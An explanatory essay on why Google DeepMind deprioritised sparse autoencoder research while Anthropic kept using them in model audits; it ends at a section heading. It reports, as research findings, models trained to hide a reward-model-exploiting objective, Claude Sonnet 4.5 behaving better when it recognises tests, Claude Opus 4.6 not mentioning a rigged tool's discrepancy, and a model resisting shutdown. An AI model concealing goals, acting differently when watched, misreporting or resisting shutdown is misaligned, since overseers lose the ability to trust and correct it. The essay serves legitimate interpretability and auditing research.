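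SAEs kept some of their advantage. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single grammar latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The two lead researchers also found such problems much easier to spot in practice with SAEs, because tools for browsing latents already existed. They thought their baseline would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important in a dataset.

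The study's main limitation is that people may want SAEs for something other than probing. A commenter on *Takeaways* argued that even an ideal SAE could lose this comparison, since some tasks depend on many small concepts and a sparse probe can use only a few. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even a model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage. Their results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers, but much weaker evidence against using them to discover something nobody has labelled.

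The study is also only partly independent of the March post. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and on SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's own collection. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from a different group, which makes it less likely that one faulty set of SAEs explains all the results.

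### Nanda's reasons

Google DeepMind based its change of plans on more than one experiment. Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made the same point in an exchange with Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who copied it into the comments under the post. Marks had objected that even a perfect SAE might not win a test of this kind. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind for three reasons taken together: several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived, or were limited to discovery.

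Smith and colleagues also cited poor results outside probing. In a 2024 attempt to make a model forget knowledge about biological weapons, SAEs were less effective than simpler methods. SAEs also performed poorly at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. On probing itself, the team cited work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did.

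The defects are harder to summarise, because researchers had found them one at a time and some overlap:

- Missing features are concepts that the model uses but for which the dictionary has no latent.
- Low sensitivity means that a latent stays inactive on many texts that contain its apparent concept, like the "living room" latent on French.
- Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stops responding to some cases because a more specific latent has taken them over.
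- Composition occurs when the SAE learns one latent for a combination of independent concepts, such as "red triangle", instead of one for each.
- Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small SAE breaks up into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which makes it unclear which size, if any, gives the model's own concepts.
- Noisy weak activations are low values of a latent that seem to have nothing to do with its concept.
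- Dense latents are active on a large share of all text, often more than 10% of tokens, and frequently have no clear meaning.

The SAE training objective itself encourages absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short", and that both are present at strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each has to activate both, so the standard penalty is 2λ. If the latent for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can give the same reconstruction alone, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Because "short" always begins with S, this change doesn't make reconstruction worse, and training favours it. The latent for "begins with S" then does not activate on "short", and a person who relies on it will wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the word's first letter.

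The same reduction in the sparsity penalty explains composition. The penalty is lower when an SAE uses one "red triangle" latent than when it uses separate "red" and "triangle" latents. In both cases, the penalty that makes the SAE's activations sparse enough to interpret also leads it to learn latents that differ from the concepts people hoped to find.

These defects may be fixable. Smith and colleagues praised Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training loss from late 2024 that seemed to substantially reduce both absorption and composition. They also wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. This is Feyerabend's difficulty in practice, because a team that cannot tell them apart cannot know whether another year of work would have been enough.

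The shortage of successes seems to have worried Nanda as much as the failures did. A single failure might only mean that researchers had chosen the wrong task. But SAEs had attracted a large share of the field's effort, and he thought that if they were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should not be this hard. In one of the few clear wins, SAEs beat baselines at stopping a model from producing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Smith and colleagues thought a concept this simple was probably easy for an SAE to capture. They saw more promise in using SAEs to audit models and to suggest hypotheses about collections of text.

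This reasoning is sensible, but how surprising the lack of successes is depends on how many serious attempts people had made. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that there were surprisingly few careful comparisons in either direction. Researchers had put a great deal of effort into SAEs, but most earlier work measured how well they reconstruct activations, and much less of it examined what they were useful for.

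### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. This was a real change, because such basic science had been one of the two main goals in Google DeepMind's earlier progress update. The team planned to work instead on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as a tool for other projects, so the decision was narrower than many summaries suggest.

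The DeepMind team thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and might never do so. They extended this judgement to close relatives of SAEs, such as transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. They also speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in these methods. However, they said that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs, and that they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

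The DeepMind team recommended that people still working on SAEs spend less time on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues took a similar view. They wrote that "many great scientific advances took years to bear fruit" and thought it reasonable to pursue a better version of SAEs, as long as nobody mistook that hope for evidence that current SAEs work well.

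Smith and colleagues set no date for reviewing the decision, but said they would return to SAEs if they saw a research direction that seemed particularly important and tractable, or if there was significant progress on the core problems of SAEs. Because the team had just reduced its own work on those problems, that progress would depend largely on other groups.

### Gemma Scope 2 and 2026

Nine months later, on 19 December, the same Google DeepMind team released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), one of the largest collections of SAEs yet published. It covers all ten Gemma 3 models, with a base and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team trained SAEs at three points in every layer, along with transcoders and some models that span several layers. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the team as saying that it stored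 about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

Google DeepMind did not present the release of Gemma Scope 2 as a reversal. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, and said it hoped the collection would be useful to others. The technical report, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives a surge of outside research as the reason for the release. Other researchers were using SAEs and transcoders to trace how a model reaches an answer in several steps, and few of them could afford to train a full set for a large model.

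The release also used what the team had learned by March. To make the chat versions, the team trained its existing SAEs further on real chats, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. It used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. A penalty on dense latents, adapted from its earlier work, removed every latent that was active more than 10% of the time. These changes address the defects on Nanda's list, but McDougall and colleagues did not test whether they helped SAEs beat linear probes. They evaluated reconstruction, sparsity and automated readability scores, and noted that researchers still did not agree on a reliable measure of SAE quality. They listed practical tasks with simple baselines among the open problems for other people to work on.

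According to the same list, their interests had shifted towards tracing computations through a model and debugging strange behaviour, and they were less excited about new SAE designs. That fits the move from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability that Google DeepMind's team announced in the same month. It also resembles Musgrave's advice to shrink a struggling programme without ending it. Google DeepMind funded a large set of tools and left others to do much of the work of finding uses for them.

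Little is public about how the team has used SAEs in 2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team now focuses more on getting its work into production. In several 2026 posts, Nanda and his co-authors study other ways of turning activations into readable text. The company may still use SAEs routinely in-house, but the team has not announced a return to fundamental SAE research.

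## What has Anthropic done with sparse autoencoders since 2025?

Anthropic continued to use SAEs after Google DeepMind deprioritised them, but its work changed. Some of the work it has published since March 2025 tries to improve SAEs themselves. More of it uses SAEs to inspect Claude models before release, and two of its main interpretability papers of 2026 introduce methods that work without an SAE.

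### The auditing game

In March 2025, the month of Google DeepMind's announcement, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to discover it. This exercise is a better test than a probing contest of whether SAEs can find unexpected concepts, because the investigators do not know what they are looking for but the organisers can check their answer.

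*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. The model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a bias against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to do more than list odd behaviours and must find their common cause, which is that the model exploits what it has learned about errors in reward models.

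Four teams played the original game. Three found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data, and conversations with the model. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. This was encouraging for SAEs, but the successful teams also had other tools, and four teams are too few to show which tool made the difference. The same people also cannot play the game again, because they already know the answer.

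AI agents can play the auditing game as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The tools that mattered most for winning were interpretability and semantic search, which retrieves training documents by meaning instead of exact wording. Anthropic cautioned that the win rates may not carry over to other models, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

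The success of semantic search raised the possibility that the SAE had worked mostly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. This would explain why, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents in the 2025 study could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Searching with an SAE would still be useful to a company auditing its own models, but ordinary search is cheaper, and neither will help much if no single document explains the behaviour.

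Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with a different agent and with an SAE trained only on general data. The SAE did not reliably improve the agents' results in any configuration. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected the behaviours. Agents using semantic search did well when they could search only the early training data, because many searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. They did worse when they could search all the training data, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly looked there.

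One artificial model is a narrow basis for judging a tool. Anthropic has released an open-source replica of the game's model and built AuditBench, a larger set of models with hidden behaviours. Some of these models would have made poor tests without extra training, because they revealed their hidden behaviour when asked. In Anthropic's tests, models given a behaviour through synthetic documents revealed it on more than half of the prompts, and the most effective extra training reduced this to under 2%.

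### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic also uses SAEs on models that nobody has deliberately made deceptive. Before releasing a model, it tests the model in invented situations where it could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on these tests in 2025, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

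Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how researchers looked for this inside the model. They trained an SAE on a middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. For each set of test prompts, they ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased. On one set of 100 scenarios, a latent for fake or suspicious content increased the most. Latents for machine-generated text, fictional content, and AI safety discussions also rose strongly on some of the tests.

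For those 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, before it had written anything. The latents therefore could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. But interpreting the ranking took a good deal of human judgement. The same top ten included latents for word fragments, JavaScript code, and colons in a data format, which someone had to decide were less interesting.

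The comparison also found changes that nobody seems to have been looking for. Two latents had become less active on the safety tests, one for "mystical" and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's behaviour had really improved. On questions that asked for the model's opinions, the largest decrease was in a latent for an AI reflecting on itself.

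To find out whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it by steering. They tried ten directions from the SAE and four much simpler ones. To make a simple direction, they took the model's activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The result, called a contrastive vector, needs two prompts and no training.

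Without steering, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in over 80% of the 100 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing each direction made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random SAE directions caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of disturbing the model. Even with steering, the model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

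Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on a test of research sabotage, but misbehaviour stayed at zero on a test about financial crime. The researchers also used the SAE latents to predict which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, without suppression, would be misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness was therefore probably one reason for the good behaviour, but these latents explained little of that behaviour.

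### Would a simpler method have been enough?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the Sonnet 4.5 audit was excellent work and a good argument against complicated methods. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he said that the ambitious aim of understanding a model almost completely had contributed nothing useful to the audit. He said the method that worked was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

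He was right that contrastive vectors worked, but the audit does not show that they worked better than the SAE. When the researchers repeated the steering in longer conversations, at least two directions, the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content and the contrastive vector for fictional scenarios, increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The comparison also wasn't controlled, because the researchers gave all the SAE directions the same length but let the lengths of the contrastive vectors vary. If the two methods were about equally good, though, there was no reason to train an SAE just for the steering.

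An SAE could still have been worth training for the comparison between versions of the model, since a contrastive vector requires someone to have chosen a concept already. But the researchers had other evidence of evaluation awareness, beginning with the model's own frequent remarks. They also used a method called logit diff amplification, which needs no SAE. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every possible word a score, called a logit. The method exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model:

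amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If the new model gives a word a score of 3 and the old one gives it 1, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 5. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 this way made the model mention tests sooner and more often. It also made the model blunter, which the researchers attributed to training against flattery.

The SAE therefore confirmed and added detail to a suspicion the researchers already had. It may have been more useful for revealing changes they were not looking for, such as reduced activity in the latents for harmful AI characters. This fits Nanda's remark in the same talk that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

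### Claude audits in 2026

Anthropic continued to use SAEs in its 2026 audits, as one tool among several. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But to steer the model's evaluation awareness, the researchers used contrastive vectors, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Contrastive vectors are simpler than SAEs and seem to have become a standard tool for that task.

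In 2025, Anthropic used learned dictionaries mainly to build attribution graphs, which map how a model arrived at a particular answer. The nodes of a graph are latents, and its links estimate how much each latent contributed to others and to the output. Anthropic's researchers used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before writing the line. In a later case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The graph showed that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and that a latent for "ends in 91" from this earlier calculation had outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. A probe for a single concept could not have shown all of this. But because the graph is made of latents, it leaves out any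 concept missing from the dictionary.

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the audit, lists latents for strategic manipulation, bypassing security, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. The researchers found the latents that affected the model's behaviour by using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a latent changed slightly. The audit also included Anthropic's probes for emotions, so SAEs had not replaced more direct ways of reading a concept.

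Researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly. They find the latents that were active in it, then use them to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, describes this routine and its two main difficulties. Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of latent activations to look through, and many of the latents concern grammar or word choice.

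### Averaging a whole turn

The June update also contains the clearest recent example of Anthropic improving SAEs themselves. An ordinary SAE decomposes the activation at one token. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead trained an SAE to reconstruct the average activation across all the tokens in a turn (one complete message from the user or the assistant).

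Averaging over a turn reduces the number of latents to read. If 100 latents are active at each token of a 300-token reply, an ordinary SAE produces 30,000 activations, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same sparsity produces 100. Averaging also gives more weight to concepts that persist. A concept present at strength 1 throughout the reply still has strength 1 in the average, but one present at strength 1 for a single token falls to 1/300.

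In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 (the correct answer is 88). The most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

The team trained both kinds of SAE on an open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the results. When the judge used the latents to pick the right turn from ten, the turn-averaged SAE scored 74% and the ordinary one 95%. The ordinary SAE had an advantage here because its latents often reveal particular words. But when the judge chose the more complete description of a turn, it picked the turn-averaged SAE's 77% of the time.

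These results suggest that turn-averaged SAEs are a better starting point for reading a transcript, but worse for finding details in it. The results do not show an advantage over methods without an SAE. On this puzzle, a turn-averaged SAE would have to do better than a language model asked to read the conversation and point out the mistake. It would be more impressive if the latents revealed something a careful reader of the text would miss.

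### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, keeps the basic idea of an autoencoder but has no dictionary. It compresses an activation into a paragraph of English and then tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph. The method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description z of the activation h, and the other turns z back into an activation, AR(z). Training adjusts both to make this loss small on average:

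loss = |h − AR(z)|²

The NLA's loss is the reconstruction term from an SAE's loss, without the sparsity penalty, and nothing in it requires the description to be readable or even true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and then penalised the copy that writes the descriptions for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and reordered their points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

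The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations, roughly comparable to the 65% that the SAEs achieved on Claude 3 Sonnet, although the models and layers differ. Their great advantage is that a description can express a whole thought instead of a list of separate concepts.

The best example of a discovery comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one of these transcripts, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A search for mismatched languages might also have found these examples without the NLA.

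NLAs were also better than SAEs in the repeated auditing game. Without access to training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without one found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The comparison gave the NLA some advantages. Its two models began as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already contained what that model had learned about the invented study, whereas an SAE has to learn its dictionary from activations alone. This advantage is fair, since an auditor at a real company could use it too. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the NLA described individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor who did not already know the answer might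 have chosen the wrong layer.

The biggest fault of NLAs is that they produce false claims. A description may mention a sentence that never appeared in the conversation, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. Researchers can check claims about the text much more easily than claims about what the model was computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to rely on general themes and on claims that recur over several tokens, and to confirm them by other means. For the rigged calculation, an NLA's description first suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. The attribution graph then supported this, so SAEs were still useful for checking NLAs, even though NLAs had outperformed them.

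NLA descriptions also contained more evidence of evaluation awareness than the models' own words did. On a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the descriptions suggested awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strongly a model "believes" it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might detect the same thing, and those would need far less compute. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring.

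### Using the model's own vocabulary

In July, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced another way to read activations as words. The method, called the Jacobian lens, does not use a trained SAE. It estimates what an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

The researchers take a layer's activation h and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the numbers in the model's final layer. These effects form a table called a Jacobian matrix. The matrix differs from one text to another, so they average it over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a single matrix J for the layer. Multiplying h by J gives h's typical effect on the final layer, and the model's usual output step converts this into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The researchers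 use the highest-scoring words as a description of the activation.

The lens is more closely related to SAEs than this procedure suggests. It gives every entry in the vocabulary its own direction, so there are more directions than dimensions. The researchers focus on activations that they can write as a sum of a few of these directions. An SAE makes a similar assumption, but the lens takes its directions from the model's vocabulary, so each one already has a label.

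The lens's fixed dictionary is also a limitation, since the basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and it captures only a small part of the model's activity. Anthropic reported that when the researchers suppressed that part, Claude could still converse normally but lost much of its ability to reason in several steps. If this is right, the lens captures much of what an auditor cares about, even though it leaves out most of what a complete decomposition would have to include.

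The lens has already found some of the same things as the SAEs. In alignment tests it brought up words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for those words, the model sometimes showed bad behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens brought up "reward" and "bias", the connection that the SAE had missed in the repeated auditing game. This suggests that researchers can sometimes find a hidden concept without training a dictionary or a pair of language models, although the experiment did not test whether an auditor could win the game with the lens.

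### Where Anthropic's effort goes now

By mid-2026, Anthropic's published work had moved away from its 2024 programme of training larger and larger SAEs to get closer to a complete list of a model's concepts. The company still trains SAEs for its audits and calls them valuable. But its most prominent new methods produce words directly, and it presents them mainly as ways to find and explain worrying behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to add NLA checks for evaluation awareness to future audits. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author of their paper, had earlier led the comparison of SAEs with linear probes on 113 datasets.

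Anthropic's publications are an imperfect guide to its priorities, because outsiders can't tell how many people or how much computing power it assigns to SAEs, or whether it has made improvements that it keeps private. Outsiders also can't easily judge how productive SAEs are in audits. A system card describes the latents that led to useful findings, but a fair comparison with methods that need fewer resources would also have to count the hours researchers spent on latents that did not.

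## Why did the two laboratories diverge?

Google DeepMind publicly explained why it cut back on SAEs. Readers have to piece together Anthropic's reasons for continuing from its papers, an essay by its chief executive and remarks by its staff. The most direct argument between the two sides is a short exchange on X in March 2025 between Sam Marks of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Both were speaking for themselves, not their employers.

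### What Marks and Nanda disagreed about

Google DeepMind found that probes limited to a few SAE latents generalised worse than linear probes. Nanda took this as evidence against the hope that SAEs break activations into a clean and complete set of concepts. Marks thought the experiment tested a different claim, that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That claim could be false even if the SAE were perfect.

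This is a good objection to the sparse probes, and Smith and colleagues partly conceded it, writing that they had become much more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should win such a test. The objection is weaker against their finding that even a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction generalised worse than one on the original activations, because a perfect SAE's reconstruction would lose no information.

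Marks would have preferred a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his co-authors had run such a test in an earlier project, using biographies in which gender was correlated with profession. A classifier trained to recognise professions had partly learned to recognise gender instead. With their method, called SHIFT, a person looks through the latents the classifier relies on and switches off the ones about gender. The method doesn't require labelled examples that separate gender from profession.

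Another researcher then matched SHIFT's performance by deleting gendered words. Marks accepted the criticism and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He worried that the method might have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting those words.

Marks also disputed what people should conclude when an SAE loses to another method. He argued that a loss to another interpretability method counts only against SAEs, while a loss to a method that involves no interpretability should make people think interpretability as a whole matters less. He counted linear probes as a non-interpretability method when researchers use them only as classifiers, since nobody then has to understand what the probe has found. He applied the same reasoning when semantic search did well in Anthropic's own auditing game, taking the result almost entirely as a sign that people can understand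 training data without interpretability.

The argument defends SAEs only by attributing their problems to interpretability more broadly. A laboratory that accepted it in March 2025 would have had a reason to cut back on interpretability in general. Google DeepMind's team moved partly in that direction later that year, when it expanded its work to include projects it did not consider interpretability.

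Marks also thought the choice of tasks showed bad judgement. He wanted tasks where interpretability had a realistic chance of doing something that other methods could not, but he admitted that he had mostly made his suggestions in private comments and messages. Nanda agreed that the choice could have been much better and asked for ideas. He still held that if people justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAEs had done slightly worse than the linear probe, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts.

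### Problems without labels

In a later comment under the post, Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He suspected that Nanda attributed nearly all of the value to such discoveries. Marks thought most of the value lies in cases where people know what they are worried about but cannot collect data that isolates it.

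In one of his examples, a model might answer questions with its own view or with the answer it predicts its human judge will believe. If these answers match on every question in the training data, no labels can distinguish the two strategies, and a probe could learn to detect either one. Someone who could read the model's latents might be able to see which strategy it was using.

A commenter asked whether this problem would arise if a company put as much effort into creating data as it would otherwise put into interpretability. It apparently did not arise for the biographies, since deleting some words was enough. Suitable data is harder to think of when a model knows much more than its judges, and Marks's case for interpretability is strongest there. But he was describing something interpretability might do in future, and an SAE would not help if it had learned no latent for the difference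 between the two strategies.

The two sides were closer on patience than their argument suggests. Marks wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful". Smith and colleagues had started from nearly the same premise when they decided to test SAEs on a practical task. The two sides disagreed about whether SAEs were already useful enough, but neither asked for leniency because SAEs were young.

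### Different hopes for SAEs

Google DeepMind's team took up SAEs in the hope that they might provide an interpretable representation of any activation, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its late-2025 account of its change of direction. Marks, by contrast, had treated them as a kind of clustering loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. He agreed that SAEs had disappointed people who hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes.

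Marks had expected less, so he had less reason to be disappointed. This is well documented, but it does not explain the behaviour of his employer, Anthropic, whose leadership had some of the highest hopes of anyone. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years. Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025) dates the essay to 24 April 2025, about a month after Google DeepMind's announcement.

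SAEs were still far from that goal. Amodei said Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so Anthropic would have found about 3% of them or less. Even the 30 million figure is generous, because it includes the many latents that never became active when Anthropic checked.

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he later argued against this in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post he wrote in a personal capacity. He first framed the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a correction saying that Amodei had not gone that far. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda said he wanted to catch deceptive AI with medium reliability and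 thought that no field of safety research could offer much more.

Amodei and Nanda openly disagreed about how far interpretability could go. Their disagreement is a plausible reason for the two laboratories to invest differently in the field as a whole. It is a weaker explanation for their different treatment of SAEs, since someone could share Amodei's optimism and still think SAEs were the wrong method.

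### Different tasks

In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that other methods had outperformed SAEs at detecting a concept with plenty of labelled examples, and Anthropic reported that teams using SAEs, among other tools, had uncovered a hidden objective. Each laboratory may naturally have given more weight to its own result.

That is an inference, though, and the two groups knew of each other's work. Smith and colleagues cited Anthropic's auditing work as a reason to keep SAEs for investigating mysterious failures, and Nanda said it had partly inspired his own interest in such tasks. Marks knew about the probing results and called them valuable. By the end of March the two groups had largely the same evidence, so they must have differed mostly in how they judged it.

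### Different standards of proof

Google DeepMind's team had changed its mind about what counts as progress. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce its SAEs' reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this a significant tactical mistake, because the team could not say what a lower but non-zero error meant for anything it wanted to do. The team also felt that, in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable in general. It came to think that even attempts to reverse-engineer a whole model should be judged by their results on practical tasks.

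The team also judged SAEs against what they cost, and did not think they were useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

For evidence, Amodei pointed instead to the number of features Anthropic had found, the circuits it had traced, and the auditing game. He did not compare these results with what simpler methods could do. He acknowledged a gap between this scientific progress and practical value, and presented the auditing game as an early attempt to close it.

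The two companies' public statements clearly differ, but not everyone at Anthropic measured progress the way Amodei did. Marks has written that people often underrate checking whether a method beats its baselines.

The two laboratories also used SAEs for different purposes. Google DeepMind was asking whether they deserved a large share of researchers' time, while someone auditing a model before release asks whether an SAE might reveal a problem that the other tools have missed. An SAE can be useful in an audit without deserving that much research time, because one good lead may be worth the trouble even if most of the latents are uninformative. This is probably the best explanation for why the two laboratories acted differently on similar evidence, although it is inferred from their work and neither has given it as a reason.

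### The 2027 target

In his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, with the goal that by 2027 it "can reliably detect most model problems". He encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage over its competitors, especially in industries where customers value an explanation for each decision.

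These are documented reasons for Anthropic to keep funding interpretability, but they don't require it to use SAEs. Anthropic had published the auditing game before the essay appeared, so the target cannot explain that work. Amodei also said the company had moved on from individual features to circuits, although its circuits were still made of features from learned dictionaries. With a deadline about two years away, Anthropic could equally have dropped a method that was improving too slowly. This is speculation, but after making a public promise, the company might have found it awkward to admit that its best-known method had disappointed.

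Google DeepMind's team also felt that time was short. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it wrote that it wanted its work to pay off within about ten years and particularly valued work that would pay off within two to five. The two laboratories still drew different conclusions about SAEs.

### Team size, tools and access to models

A large team has enough people to keep a doubtful method going while it tries others. This might explain Anthropic's choice if its team were much bigger than Google DeepMind's, but neither Amodei's essay nor Google DeepMind's posts give team sizes. Size can also make it easier to change approach. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the new approach particularly suited a laboratory of Google DeepMind's size, because such a laboratory could work through a series of practical tasks.

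Existing tools are a more promising explanation, since most of the work on an SAE comes before anyone uses it. Suppose training and labelling a dictionary takes ten weeks and then saves one week on each investigation. A team starting from nothing needs more than ten investigations to save time overall, while a team that already has the dictionary saves time from the first. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a new model usually needs a new dictionary. Anthropic could still reuse its code, its software for browsing latents and its researchers' experience, but Google DeepMind had all of these as well.

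Both companies have their own production models, so access to such models does not explain the divergence either, but they published different kinds of work. Google DeepMind's probing study used a fairly small open model, while Anthropic trained SAEs on the Claude models it was selling or about to release. Anthropic's researchers therefore had regular occasions to look for unexpected problems, the task for which SAEs seem most useful.

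Google DeepMind's researchers also investigated strange behaviour, but sometimes found that they did not need anything as complicated as an SAE. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda described a model that interfered with attempts to shut it down. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused. It had been told to finish some maths problems, and a shutdown would have prevented that. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting, and they ended the project. Nanda told this story after the March decision, so it does not show what caused the decision, but a team with several experiences like this will have little reason to go back to SAEs.

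### Reluctance to write off past work

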